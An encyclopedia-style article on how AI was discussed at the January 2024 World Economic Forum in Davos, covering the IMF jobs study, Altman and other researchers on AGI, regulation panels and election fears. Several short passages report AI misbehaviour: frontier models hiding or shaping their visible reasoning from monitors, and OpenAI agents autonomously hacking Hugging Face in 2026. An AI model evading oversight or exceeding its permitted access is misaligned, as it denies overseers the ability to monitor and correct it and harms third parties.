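# Artificial intelligence at the 2024 World Economic Forum annual meeting in Davos

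## Davos and the state of AI in January 2024

The World Economic Forum is a Swiss foundation that brings company heads, politicians, academics and campaigners together each January in Davos, a resort town in the Alps. Its 54th annual meeting ran from 15 to 19 January 2024 under the theme "Rebuilding Trust". Artificial intelligence (AI) dominated the meeting, overshadowing climate change and the wars in Gaza and Ukraine, according to Swissinfo's *The numbers that shaped debate at WEF 2024* (2024). The speakers included Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Satya Nadella, chief executive of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Several of the field's best-known researchers also spoke, as did officials from Washington, Brussels and Singapore whose governments were deciding how to regulate AI.

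### Who attends and who pays

Klaus Schwab, a business professor in Geneva, founded the World Economic Forum in 1971. In its *Annual Report 2023-2024* (2024), the Forum calls itself "the international organization for public-private cooperation" and stresses its independence. Chatham House's *Five things to know about WEF’s Davos conference* (2023) describes it more plainly as "a forum for world leaders to meet business" and identifies it as the source of the phrase "Davos Man", a label for an emerging global superclass.

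The World Economic Forum's *Rebuilding Trust* (2024), a press release of 9 January, announced more than 2,800 participants, including about 1,600 business leaders and more than 300 public figures, over 60 of them heads of state or government. It also announced more than 150 experts and heads of universities, research institutes and think tanks, and just over 40 leaders of trade unions, non-governmental organisations and religious bodies. On those figures, business leaders made up more than half of the participants and civil society between one and two per cent, although the latter included the heads of Human Rights Watch and the International Trade Union Confederation. According to Swissinfo, 28% of participants were women.

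Companies pay an annual subscription for the right to send people, then buy a ticket for each person. The exact prices for 2024 are hard to establish. Semafor's *Inside the Davos cash machine* (2024), published on the first day of the meeting, cites a Forum spokesman's figure of CHF 15,000 ($17,600) a year for the cheapest business partnership. Its figure for the most expensive, CHF 600,000 ($705,000), dates from 2017, and tickets cost tens of thousands more. An older explainer, Swissinfo's *Ten questions about the World Economic Forum*, gives an entrance fee of roughly CHF 25,000 per person. Prices have probably risen since, as Fortune (2026) reported subscriptions of about $75,000 to $758,000 and badges of up to $35,000 as of 2025. A top-tier company that sent three executives in January 2024 would therefore have spent close to CHF 700,000 before hotel costs. Political leaders and activists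 attend free, according to Business Insider.

The World Economic Forum earns far more from subscriptions than from tickets to Davos. By mid-2024 it had 884 partner companies, 121 of them in the top "strategic" tier, and it took in CHF 271 million from partnerships and memberships over the year. Partners paid an average of at most about CHF 300,000 each, since ordinary members paid part of that sum. The Davos meeting brought in only 9% of total revenue, according to the Forum's accounts. The companies are buying a year-round relationship, and the week in January is its most visible part.

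Davos effectively hosts two events that week. The Forum organises the official programme, which takes place mostly in the Congress Centre, behind a security line. Companies, news organisations, governments and charities hold side events in hotels and along the Promenade, the main street, where technology and consulting firms take over shops and cafés. According to *A global development insider's guide to Davos* (Donback, 2024), many visitors have a hotel or affiliate badge that does not admit them to the Congress Centre, so people arranging a meeting first have to check which venues the other person can enter. The side events may draw more people than the official programme. Constellation Research (2024), an analyst firm, put the number of official delegates at 2,700 and the number of side programme visitors at another 5,000.

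Donback also spoke to Rebecca Riddell of the charity Oxfam America, who defended going to Davos as a way to hold leaders to account but added that it "is not a democratic space". Nobody at Davos can pass a law or sign a treaty on the Forum's behalf, so the Forum can influence AI policy only through the people who meet there and the ideas they take home.

### The programme

Attendance was about as planned. Feingold's *In pictures*, the Forum's photographic record of the week, reports close to 3,000 participants from 120 countries and more than 200 public sessions. The full programme had more than 450 sessions and workshops, according to ANI's news agency report *World Economic Forum 2024* (2024). The public sessions are well documented because the Forum streamed them, but a record of a side event exists only if the host or a reporter made one.

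The World Economic Forum's *Davos 2024* (2024) lists four themes for the programme: security and cooperation, growth and jobs, climate and energy, and "Artificial Intelligence as a Driving Force for the Economy and Society". The title of the last theme presents AI primarily as a driving force, with its risks left to individual sessions.

The 2024 meeting seems to have had about 25 sessions with AI as their subject and about 50 with AI as a substantial part. Oreskovic (2024), in *Davos looks like an AI conference*, cited a tally by the New York Times newsletter DealBook of more than two dozen sessions directly on AI. Swissinfo counted at least 50 on the official programme that touched on it. *AI and Digital @ WEF 2024 in Davos* (2024), from the Diplo foundation's Digital Watch project, covered 49 public sessions on AI and digital topics together. About 70 more sessions took place at the AI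 House, a side venue on the Promenade whose sponsors included Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology.

Diplo used software to sort the arguments in its 49 sessions by tone. The software labelled 1,975 of the 3,425 arguments positive and 674 negative. An argument can be positive without favouring AI, so the ratio is only a rough measure of the mood, but it is consistent with the theme's positive title.

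The main AI sessions ran from Tuesday to Thursday. *AI* (Pomeroy and Myers, 2024), the Forum's running account, lists Tuesday's sessions as a panel of AI researchers and company founders on where the models were heading, Nadella's conversation with Schwab, and a discussion of access to AI in poorer countries. On Wednesday, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, discussed regulation with officials from the White House, the European Commission and Singapore, and chief executives discussed jobs. Altman's panel was on Thursday, alongside sessions on schools, copyright and geopolitics.

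### A year of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so the 2024 meeting was the first for which companies and governments had had a full year to react to it. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, an AI system trained to predict what comes next in a text. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions on an enormous quantity of writing. To answer a question, the model produces a likely continuation piece by piece. Further training, much of it on human ratings of sample answers, makes the model follow instructions. Because the model generates its answers instead of looking them up, it can also produce fluent but false statements, called hallucinations.

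A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that other companies can build products on. The same model can draft contracts, write software and summarise medical notes. The term mattered to the officials at Davos because a law written for particular uses, such as hiring or medical diagnosis, does not obviously cover a model not built for any particular use.

OpenAI's best released model that week was GPT-4, then ten months old. GZERO Media's *Different views* quotes Altman recalling a "two-week freak-out" over GPT-4, after which users began to complain that it was slow. Expectations in business were still high, and nearly all the chief economists surveyed by the Forum expected productivity gains from AI to become economically significant in high-income countries within five years.

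Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. OpenAI had made AGI its declared goal, but speakers at Davos defined it differently, which explained some of their disagreement about how near it was. Alignment means getting an AI system to act on the values and intentions it is meant to have. A misaligned chatbot may insult a user or provide a recipe for a poison. People also worry that if a misaligned system were more capable than its operators, they could no longer correct it.

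OpenAI had nearly broken apart two months earlier. On 17 November 2023 its board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was back with a largely new board. He arrived in Davos as the best-known person in the industry.

### Rules in place and rules pending

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that, among other things, required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the federal government. The order rested on presidential authority alone, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In November 2023 Britain hosted governments and companies at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration supporting international cooperation on AI risks but made no specific binding commitments.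 In December European Union negotiators agreed on the AI Act, which places heavier duties on riskier uses of AI and some duties on makers of general-purpose models. The European Parliament and the member states had not yet adopted the act when the Davos meeting took place, and it entered into force in August 2024.

Neither the United States nor the European Union had a dedicated AI statute in force for models like GPT-4 when the meeting opened. The details of the pending European law and nearly all of American policy could still be influenced. The Forum was also working on AI governance through its AI Governance Alliance, a body of companies, governments and academics. The alliance had held its first event in San Francisco in November 2023, and it published three briefing papers on governance around the time of the Davos meeting.

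### The International Monetary Fund's 40%

On Sunday 14 January, the day before the meeting opened, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) published a staff study of AI and work. Throughout the week, people at Davos repeated its main figure, that AI would affect almost 40% of jobs worldwide. The IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, who also sat on the Forum's board of trustees, promoted the study in a blog post.

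Some coverage made the figure more alarming than it was. GZERO Media wrote that 40% of jobs could be "adversely impacted", but the study described them as "exposed" to AI, a term that can include jobs in which AI will make workers more productive. Xinhua's *IMF chief says AI will affect almost 40% of jobs worldwide* (2024) used the neutral verb "affect".

Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues (2024), in *Gen-AI*, built the estimate in three steps. They started with an existing index that compares ten applications of AI with 52 human abilities and weights the overlap by how much each ability matters in a given occupation. They counted occupations that scored above the median as highly exposed. Next, they divided the exposed occupations using a second index, "complementarity", which reflects how strongly society is likely to insist that a human stay in charge. Judges score high on both indexes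 because AI can do much of their reading, but few people would accept a verdict from an unsupervised machine. Clerical workers and telemarketers are also highly exposed, but their complementarity is much lower. Finally, they used employment data from 142 countries to count the workers in each category.

| Country group | Exposed, AI more likely to assist | Exposed, AI more likely to replace tasks | All exposed |
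|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 27% | 33% | 60% |
| Emerging market economies | 16% | 24% | 40% |
| Low-income countries | 8% | 18% | 26% |

Rich countries have more jobs exposed to AI because more of their people work in offices and fewer on farms. But a larger share of the exposed jobs is at risk in poor countries, roughly two thirds compared with a little over half in rich ones. Georgieva (2024), in *AI Will Transform the Global Economy. Let’s Make Sure It Benefits Humanity*, described these at-risk jobs as ones where AI could lower labour demand, wages and hiring, and which might disappear in extreme cases.

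Because the 40% depends on a cut-off at the median, it reflects how occupations rank against one another, not how capable AI is in absolute terms. If the systems of 2024 had been half as good, or twice as good, at everything, the ranking and therefore the 40% would have stayed the same. The figure is also not a forecast for a particular date. Cazzaniga and colleagues held the tasks in each occupation and the size of each sector fixed, assumed that a given occupation involves the same work everywhere, and left out how fast firms would adopt AI and at what cost. They also judged case by case which decisions people would refuse to hand over to AI, and expected those attitudes to change. The note carries the usual disclaimer that it gives its authors' views and not the IMF's.

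The study's conclusions about inequality were more conditional than Georgieva's. In its simulations, earnings become more unequal if AI mainly assists people who are already well paid, and owners of capital also gain, but most workers' incomes still rise if productivity gains are large enough. Georgieva concluded in her post that AI would probably worsen overall inequality "in most scenarios", and she called for social safety nets and retraining. At an event in Zurich in May, she warned of misinformation as well as inequality, and Fortune (2024) placed her in "the concerned camp".

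## Sam Altman and the AI researchers on artificial general intelligence

Altman attended Davos for the first time in 2024 and drew "rock star crowds", according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI's board was 'sort of just neglected'* (Chan and Keaten, 2024). He spoke at side events run by Bloomberg, Axios and The Economist before joining a panel on the official programme on Thursday. He mostly reassured the business audience, predicting that AGI would come fairly soon but matter less than people expected.

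### A softer forecast

At the Bloomberg event, Altman said that AGI could arrive in the "reasonably close-ish future". CNBC Africa quotes him as saying that it would change the world and jobs "much less than we all think". On Wednesday 17 January, he and Nadella spoke with Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist. Altman told her that nobody agreed any more on what AGI meant, and that the world would "freak out for two weeks" when it came and then carry on. According to VentureBeat, he also called AGI a "surprisingly continuous thing", meaning that OpenAI would release a better model every year, without a sudden break.

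Altman had sounded more worried in 2023. In a blog post that February, he wrote that a misaligned superintelligent AGI "could cause grievous harm to the world". He told ABC News that year that people should be happy OpenAI was "a little bit scared" of its technology. In May, he signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

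CNBC Africa links the change of tone to the attention OpenAI was getting from regulators, and VentureBeat links it to the Davos audience and OpenAI's new board. Both explanations are plausible but rest mainly on timing. Altman was also inconsistent that week. On Thursday he said that people who feared AI were not "guaranteed to be wrong". Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of The Atlantic, recalled hearing him argue at a dinner on Monday that OpenAI should build a machine that exceeds AGI and give it away to reduce inequality. In the Axios interview on Wednesday, reported by Morrone (2024) in *Axios AI+*, he said he expected AI to "help vastly accelerate the rate of scientific discovery", though not in 2024. It is hard to see how AI could do that and still change the world less than people thought.

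The prediction about science has held up well, at least in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*). Altman has since dropped the calming tone. In December 2026, he called progress astonishing and said OpenAI's next models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe (Deccan Chronicle, *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'*, 2026).

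The prediction about jobs is harder to judge because Altman never said how much change "we all" expected. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a labour market research group, and RAISE US estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, a gap equal to roughly one per cent of all American jobs. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023 while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs, according to Axios' *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). The gap came from companies not hiring rather than layoffs, and the report named AI only as a possible cause. The decline began five months after ChatGPT's release, so AI probably did not start it.

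### The clause that depended on AGI

The definition of AGI had commercial consequences, which gave Minton Beddoes a reason to press Altman on it. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work", and OpenAI's board had the power to decide when the company had built one. Microsoft's licence covered only technology developed before then. Microsoft's largest AI investment therefore depended on the judgement of a board that had surprised the company two months earlier by dismissing Altman.

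Altman played this down, saying that the charter gave the board "a moment to reconsider" and that OpenAI hoped to keep selling its products. Nadella seemed unconcerned too, and pointed out that governments would also have a say. When Minton Beddoes asked about a surprise declaration by a future board, Altman joked that he believed in learning lessons early, "when the stakes are relatively low".

OpenAI and Microsoft may already have had a private definition of AGI when Altman, sitting next to the head of Microsoft, said that nobody agreed on what the term meant. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a December 2024 report by The Information about an undisclosed 2023 agreement between the two companies. According to the report, the agreement said OpenAI would have achieved AGI only once it had systems able to generate the maximum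 profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

The companies have rewritten the terms twice since then:

| Terms | Who decides that OpenAI has reached AGI | Effect on Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| In force in January 2024 | OpenAI's board | No rights to AGI systems |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, with verification by an independent expert panel | Exclusivity and revenue share end, as do rights to research methods; rights to models and products continue to 2032 |
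| April 2026 | No role for AGI in the published terms | Non-exclusive licence to 2032; capped payments from OpenAI to 2030 |

OpenAI (2025) announced the October terms as part of a restructuring that left Microsoft with about 27% of OpenAI's for-profit company. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that it was still unclear how the panel would work and which definition it would use. Microsoft (2026) then announced that OpenAI's payments would continue "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Willison infers from that phrase that the clause no longer applies, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that it is gone. Under the old clause, OpenAI's board could have withheld its most powerful system from its largest investor. Microsoft now keeps its licence until 2032 whatever OpenAI builds.

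### Explanations, alignment and time

On Thursday 18 January Altman joined "Technology in a Turbulent World", a panel with the heads of Salesforce, Accenture and Pfizer and the British finance minister, Jeremy Hunt. The moderator, Fareed Zakaria of CNN, asked whether people would simply have to trust a black box. Altman replied that he could not inspect the 100 trillion synapses in Zakaria's brain either, but he could ask Zakaria to explain his reasoning and judge whether the steps made sense. He said AI systems would also be able to explain their reasoning "in natural language", according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. He thought researchers would also learn to look inside a model, but that people would decide whether to accept a conclusion mainly by its explanation.

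Altman's comparison assumes that the explanation describes the process that produced the answer. People sometimes make up reasons afterwards, and models can too. Altman was right that models would set out their steps in words, and leading models began doing so routinely within about a year. Relying on those words has become riskier. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute still considers visible reasoning necessary because other methods cannot yet fully replace it.

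On alignment, Altman saw "massive progress" between GPT-3 and GPT-4 in getting models to follow a set of values, but he did not expect the existing techniques to work for much more powerful systems. "We're going to need to invent new things," he said. He thought deciding whose values a model should follow was even harder. He had told Axios the day before that future products would answer differently for users with different values, and that OpenAI would have to be "somewhat uncomfortable" with some uses of its tools.

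His answer to the uncertainty was iterative deployment, OpenAI's policy of releasing successive models so that people and institutions have time to adapt and discuss rules, while OpenAI corrects its course as problems appear. The policy can work only if institutions learn faster than the models improve. The evaluator METR measures models by the length of the tasks they complete half the time, based on how long the tasks take skilled humans. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months on its largely software tasks. This steady growth supports Altman's view of AGI as continuous, but continuous progress can still be too fast for a legislature. At METR's rate, task length grows about a hundredfold in two years, whereas the EU AI Act took more than three years to get from proposal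 to entry into force.

The policy also has a gap, because the public cannot get used to models that a company keeps to itself, such as the one behind the October mathematics papers. OpenAI now seems to want more than gradual release. In November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies jointly cap how intelligent their systems may become and put safeguards in place before each increase, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

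Zakaria left the board crisis until the last minute of the panel. Altman said that OpenAI had known its board was too small and lacked experience, but had neglected the problem during a wild year. He also expected more such episodes. He said that everybody's character gets "plus 10 crazy points" with every step towards very powerful AI, so companies should spend more time preparing for strange failures. The board had asked him the day after firing him whether he would discuss coming back, he said, and he had at first refused. In hindsight, he most valued learning that his team could run the company without him. These remarks did not address the old board's complaint about his candour.

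### LeCun's four-year-old

In reply to a question about copyright on Thursday, Altman also predicted that models would learn more from less data. A student, he said, does not need 2,000 biology textbooks to learn high-school biology. Two days earlier, five researchers had argued over whether the supply of data would hold AI back. Their panel, "The Expanding Universe of Generative Models", filled in 30 seconds, according to Thompson, who moderated it.

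Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, was the most sceptical. He said that large language models were "saturating" because developers had already used nearly all the public text on the internet. He then compared that text with what a small child sees. The Forum's speech-recognition transcript garbles the powers of ten, but the sum is easy to redo:

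- A large model trains on about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). At 2 bytes each, that makes 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> bytes, which would take a person 150,000 to 200,000 years to read.
- A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. At 3,600 seconds an hour and 20 megabytes a second through the optic nerve, that makes about 1.15 × 10<sup>15</sup> bytes.

The child has therefore taken in more than 50 times as much data as the model, and LeCun considered the child "way smarter". He concluded that human-level AI would have to learn from the senses as well as from text.

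In this argument, a byte of vision counts as much as a byte of text. But much of what the eye sends is repetitive, since a room looks almost the same from one second to the next, whereas people write text to pass on what they think is worth saying. The comparison also leaves out what evolution has built into the child's brain before birth. Blind children also learn how the world works, almost certainly from far fewer bytes.

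The figure of 50 has also changed. In a later talk, LeCun said that reading a model's training text would take half a million years and that a four-year-old had seen about as much data as the biggest model, according to IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*. Roughly tripling the amount of text would reduce the ratio only from 58 to about 19, so he must also have lowered his estimate for vision. His conclusion depends on evidence that sensory data teaches something that text cannot, rather than on the factor of 50.

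LeCun said that more data would not be enough. His 16,000 hours of video equal about 30 minutes of uploads to YouTube, and nobody knew how to make machines learn well from video. He had spent nine years trying to get systems to predict the next frames of a video, and it had not worked. People can predict that a dropped pen will fall, but not its exact path. He therefore wanted systems that predict an abstract description of a scene and ignore most of the detail. Such a "world model" predicts the next state of the world from its present state and a possible action, so a machine could use it to plan a series of actions. Once it worked, he said, "nobody in their right mind" would still use current kinds of language models.

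### What the others thought was missing

Daphne Koller, who runs the drug discovery company Insitro, agreed about the data but doubted that watching was enough. Babies learn cause and effect by doing things and seeing what happens, while language models learn only associations, which cannot by themselves show whether one thing caused another. She wanted computers to design experiments, from dropping a pen to putting five chemicals into a cell.

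Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, discussed fixes that could come sooner. Language models often made mistakes when multiplying large numbers, as people do when they have to answer immediately. People do better with pencil and paper, and Ng expected a scratchpad to help models in the same way. He also described agents, systems that would take an instruction, browse the web for half an hour and return with the work done, but said this was "not totally working right now".

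Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere and a co-inventor of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, said that "we're not done with scaling". He said he would double the size of his model if someone doubled his computing power. But he agreed with LeCun that the existing method would not reach AGI by itself. Models stopped learning after release, he said. They were also getting too good for ordinary people to teach, so developers had to hire master's students and then PhDs. He thought models would eventually have to improve by debating one another and testing ideas in the world.

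Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese company 01.AI, expected progress to slow a little but remain very fast. He said that scores on a standard knowledge test had risen from the 40s and 50s to 90 in two years, and that his company had improved on existing models through better data and training rather than size. He also saw plenty of room for "gluing" tools to models, such as a search engine to reduce hallucinations or a calculator for mathematics.

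The panelists disagreed about whether AGI was the right goal. LeCun said that building intelligent machines was the way to discover the principles of intelligence, just as building aeroplanes had explained how birds fly. Koller objected that researchers were learning from current AI about *an* intelligence, not necessarily the human one. She preferred to aim at problems people are bad at, such as finding subtle patterns in biological data. Lee said that nobody had tried to teach the car to walk. Ng called AGI a great goal but did not want everyone to share it. Gomez said he would be happy to fall short of AGI if the technology created enough value.

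Nobody on the panel argued that AGI was too dangerous to pursue. That argument came up elsewhere in Davos, where LeCun debated Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. Tegmark said they agreed on more than their online quarrels suggested, but the journalist who moderated the debate for Semafor thought they mostly disagreed.

### The researchers' claims in late 2026

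Ng's and Gomez's predictions have held up best so far. METR found that public models now complete tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Ng's half hour referred to how long the agent would work, so the figures are not directly comparable. Developers also partly got around the shortage of text by training models on problems whose answers a computer can check. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem in the theory of computation that had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step, according to Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

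LeCun was therefore wrong about saturation in software and mathematics. The results fit Koller's argument better. A model can quickly and easily test a proof or a program thousands of times, which gives it something like the experiments she wanted, but it can't check chemistry in a living cell that quickly.

LeCun still holds his position but has clarified that he considers language models a dead end only as a route to human-level AI, according to Digital Watch. He said in Seoul in October that they do well at programming and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences, according to Ifeng's *Next-generation AI must understand the real world* (2026), a Chinese report based on The Korea Herald. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* quotes him calling them "completely useless, essentially" for video and industrial sensors. He left Meta after 12 years to co-found AMI Labs, which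 develops world models and reportedly raised $1 billion in its first round, according to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026).

LeCun also remains unworried about the risks. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents autonomously hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In an interview for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he blamed "leaky and horribly designed" test environments and said he had "zero concerns" about such incidents.

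LeCun still supports his view by pointing to the lack of domestic robots and of cars that can drive themselves anywhere. This lack shows that today's AI handles the physical world badly, but not that his approach would do better or that language models with cameras, tools and more training could not catch up. His central claims, that world models can learn from video at scale and that they will then replace language models, remain untested.

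## Satya Nadella and government officials on regulation and elections

On Tuesday 16 January, Nadella held his annual public conversation with Klaus Schwab. Most of it concerned science, productivity and Microsoft's products, but Schwab also pressed him on how governments should regulate AI. The next day, Microsoft's Brad Smith and three government officials discussed the same question. Nearly all of them expected countries' rules to become more alike.

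### Nadella's two-part scheme

Nadella favored treating foundation models separately from the products built on them. Under his approach, makers of large models would carry out "real rigorous evaluations" and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) before launching new ones. For applications, regulators would weigh the risk of each use and apply the sector's existing law, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. For example, OpenAI would test a model such as GPT-4 before releasing it, and a health regulator would later judge a diagnostic tool that runs on it.

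When Schwab asked whether to regulate the models or the applications, Nadella said both, because he saw two kinds of danger. He described election deepfakes and bioterrorism as "here and now", and wanted to address them with rules on applications and on the spread of information. The other danger was that AI might start to improve itself and escape human control. To prevent that, he wanted safety rules in place "before anybody uses lots of compute to produce something".

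Bioterrorism fits badly into this division. Someone who asks a general chatbot how to grow a pathogen is not using a medical or financial product, so the main safeguard is the maker's own testing. Tests before launch may come too late to prevent loss of control, since a self-improving system could do damage inside the company during training. Nadella's remark about compute suggests he saw this problem, but he did not say who would check the tests or who could stop a launch.

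Schwab also asked whether AI needed something like the UN climate conferences or the International Energy Agency. Nadella called global norms and standards "very desirable", since rules would otherwise be hard to enforce. He did not know whether there would be a new agency, but he was still hopeful because officials in every capital he visited were "talking around the same set of solutions".

### The regulation panel

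Ian Bremmer, president of the consultancy Eurasia Group, moderated Wednesday's panel, "360° on AI Regulations". He asked the speakers to assess rules other than their own, but Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, discussed the EU's. She hoped that the AI Act would be an "inspiration" for other countries, as the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, had been, and said that the EU would explain the act to other governments rather than wait for them to copy it. She had heard someone from industry say that AI would change our priorities, and she replied that it must not change fundamental rights, freedom of expression, copyright or safety.

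Arati Prabhakar, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, saw regulation mainly as a way to make AI usable. If governments could make the technology predictable, safe and trustworthy, people could apply it to climate change, health and education. She expected countries to agree on that foundation even as they competed economically and militarily.

Josephine Teo, Singapore's communications minister, said that governments were in a "divergent phase", in which each tried its own definition of the risks. She hoped they would later converge, which would help Singapore because developers would not follow separate rules for so small a market. Methods for testing whether a company used AI responsibly were still too immature to mandate, so Teo preferred guidelines and pilot schemes for them. But she could not imagine dealing with deepfakes, which she called "an assault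 on the infrastructure of fact", without some law.

Smith thought the rules were already more alike than people assumed. The AI Act had started with applications, and its drafters added foundation models after ChatGPT appeared, while the White House had started with foundation models and then covered a much wider list of issues in the executive order. The texts support his view to some extent, since both used computing power to identify the most powerful models. The American order required reports on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and the AI Act presumes a "systemic risk" above 10<sup>25</sup>.

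Smith also described how companies had helped write the White House's voluntary commitments of July 2023. In the first week of May, officials called in four companies and asked each for a first draft by the end of the month. Microsoft sent its draft about eight days later, on a Sunday. The next day, Prabhakar and the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, called to say that the draft was the first to arrive, graded it "Incomplete" and told Microsoft to build on it, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. Smith thought this had broken a familiar cycle in which officials make demands and companies call them impractical.

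He denied that the companies "got to write the blueprint", and said that civil society had later pushed for broader commitments. Prabhakar also said that the White House had consulted small companies, unions, academics and consumer advocates. But whoever writes the first draft has a lot of influence over what the others discuss, and in Smith's account the officials extended Microsoft's draft instead of starting from their own.

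No Chinese official sat on the panel, so Bremmer asked the others how having one there would have changed the conversation. Teo said China had been quite open about its rules, which were fairly light for AI used inside businesses and much stricter for services that reach the public. Jourová had read the Chinese guidelines and found many similarities with European texts. But she said China wanted to use AI to keep society under control, whereas EU negotiators had argued at length over how far to let the police use it. On that, she said, "we cannot have a common language with China". Prabhakar defended American export controls on advanced chips as narrow and aimed at military uses.

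Europe and the United States also disagreed over a Council of Europe treaty on AI that they were negotiating at the time. According to Andrews in *What a WEF conversation says about the AI governance debate*, Washington wanted to exempt companies unless a country chose to include them, and the European Commission opposed this. The treaty opened for signature in September 2024 with a compromise that lets each party decide how to deal with the private sector.

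### Light touch or guard rails

On Thursday's panel with Altman, British finance minister Jeremy Hunt argued for a "light touch". He said regulators who moved too early could "kill the golden goose before it has a chance to grow", although he also wanted to be sure that no rogue actor could use AI to build nuclear weapons. He wanted global standards to reflect liberal democratic values, but favoured talking to China so that AI did not become a tool in an arms race.

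Marc Benioff, chief executive of Salesforce, was more worried about regulators doing too little. He called the past decade of social media a disaster, in cruder words, and did not want the AI industry to repeat it. He also warned of an "AI Hiroshima", according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. Hunt and Benioff both started from the fact that nobody knew where the technology was heading. Early rules may miss the real problems, but by the time those problems are obvious, companies and users may depend too much on the technology to change it easily, as happened with social media.

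*From Sam Altman to António Guterres* (Whiting, 2024) reports that the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, had told the meeting on Tuesday that AI was "a double-edged sword". According to Caixin Global (2024), he said that humans must control machines, not the reverse, and that AI development needed a red line. Smith said much the same the next day when he claimed that every country wanted humanity to stay in control. Agreement on this general point is easy, but it does not answer Jourová's objection, which concerned a government that uses AI to control its own people.

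António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, was the harshest of the main speakers. On Wednesday, he called climate change and AI development without guard rails existential threats, and said that "we have no effective global strategy to deal with either" (World Economic Forum, 2024). He accused powerful technology companies of pursuing profits with "a reckless disregard for human rights" (ANSA, *Big Tech profits from AI with disregard for rights*, 2024). But he also asked governments to work with those companies to manage the risks.

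### Fears about the elections

European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen (2024) called 2024 "the biggest electoral year in history" in *Special Address by President von der Leyen at the World Economic Forum*. The Forum's Global Risks Report 2024, published a week before the meeting, ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe risk of the next two years and the fifth most severe of the next ten, according to Serrano (2024) in *Disinformation is a threat to our trust ecosystem*. The ranking came from a survey of about 1,500 experts and leaders in autumn 2023, so it measures their concerns rather than how much false information changes votes.

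Jourová said people had asked her about elections wherever she went in Davos. Her "nightmare" was that someone would combine AI with well-targeted disinformation to manipulate voters without their noticing, which she said would be the end of democratic elections. For now, the EU relied on voluntary agreements with technology companies to fight disinformation and label AI-made content.

The executives were generally calmer. Nadella said this was not the first election with disinformation. Altman did not think it would be "the same as before" and said it was a mistake to fight the last war. Bill Gates expected AI to make the "bad guys" more productive, while Benioff considered social media the bigger threat and said that regulators "have not done their job", according to a Bloomberg report carried by TechCentral.

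On Tuesday evening, Ravi Agrawal of Foreign Policy moderated a session called "Protecting Democracy Against Bots and Plots". Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, said generative AI made it easier to send voters tailored messages, such as false information about their polling place. The Czech foreign minister, Jan Lipavský, expected more false content and thought European regulation would deal with some of it. Reeve Givens was wary of giving governments that power because autocracies already suppress the opposition by labelling its content as misinformation. She asked whether a technology executive or a government minister should decide which information people see first, and considered neither ideal, according to Euractiv's *Davos*.

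The other speakers' proposals avoided that choice but did not fully resolve it. André Kudelski, who heads a Swiss digital security company, wanted technology that traces content to its source. Matthew Prince of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, thought the media should verify content using such tools. Tracing can show that a video is synthetic, but a genuine video can also mislead, and someone still has to decide how widely a platform spreads it.

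### The rules OpenAI set for itself

OpenAI published its election policy on Monday 15 January, the day the meeting opened. The policy banned applications for political campaigning and lobbying, chatbots that impersonate candidates, and tools that discourage people from voting. OpenAI's image generator, DALL·E, would refuse requests for pictures of real people and attach a record of origin to its images. ChatGPT would direct Americans who asked about voting procedures to an official website, according to OpenAI (2024).

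The same day, a researcher writing for the Mozilla Foundation tested the ban on campaign material. He easily generated such material without special prompting, and OpenAI did not respond. One test cannot establish how OpenAI enforced the policy over the year, but it shows that the models did not refuse his requests. Altman told Axios that he was "nervous" about the elections, but he would not say how many people worked on them and rejected the idea that a large team would solve the problem. OpenAI had far fewer people on election security than Meta or TikTok, according to Axios' *Altman says ChatGPT will have to evolve in “uncomfortable” ways* (2024).

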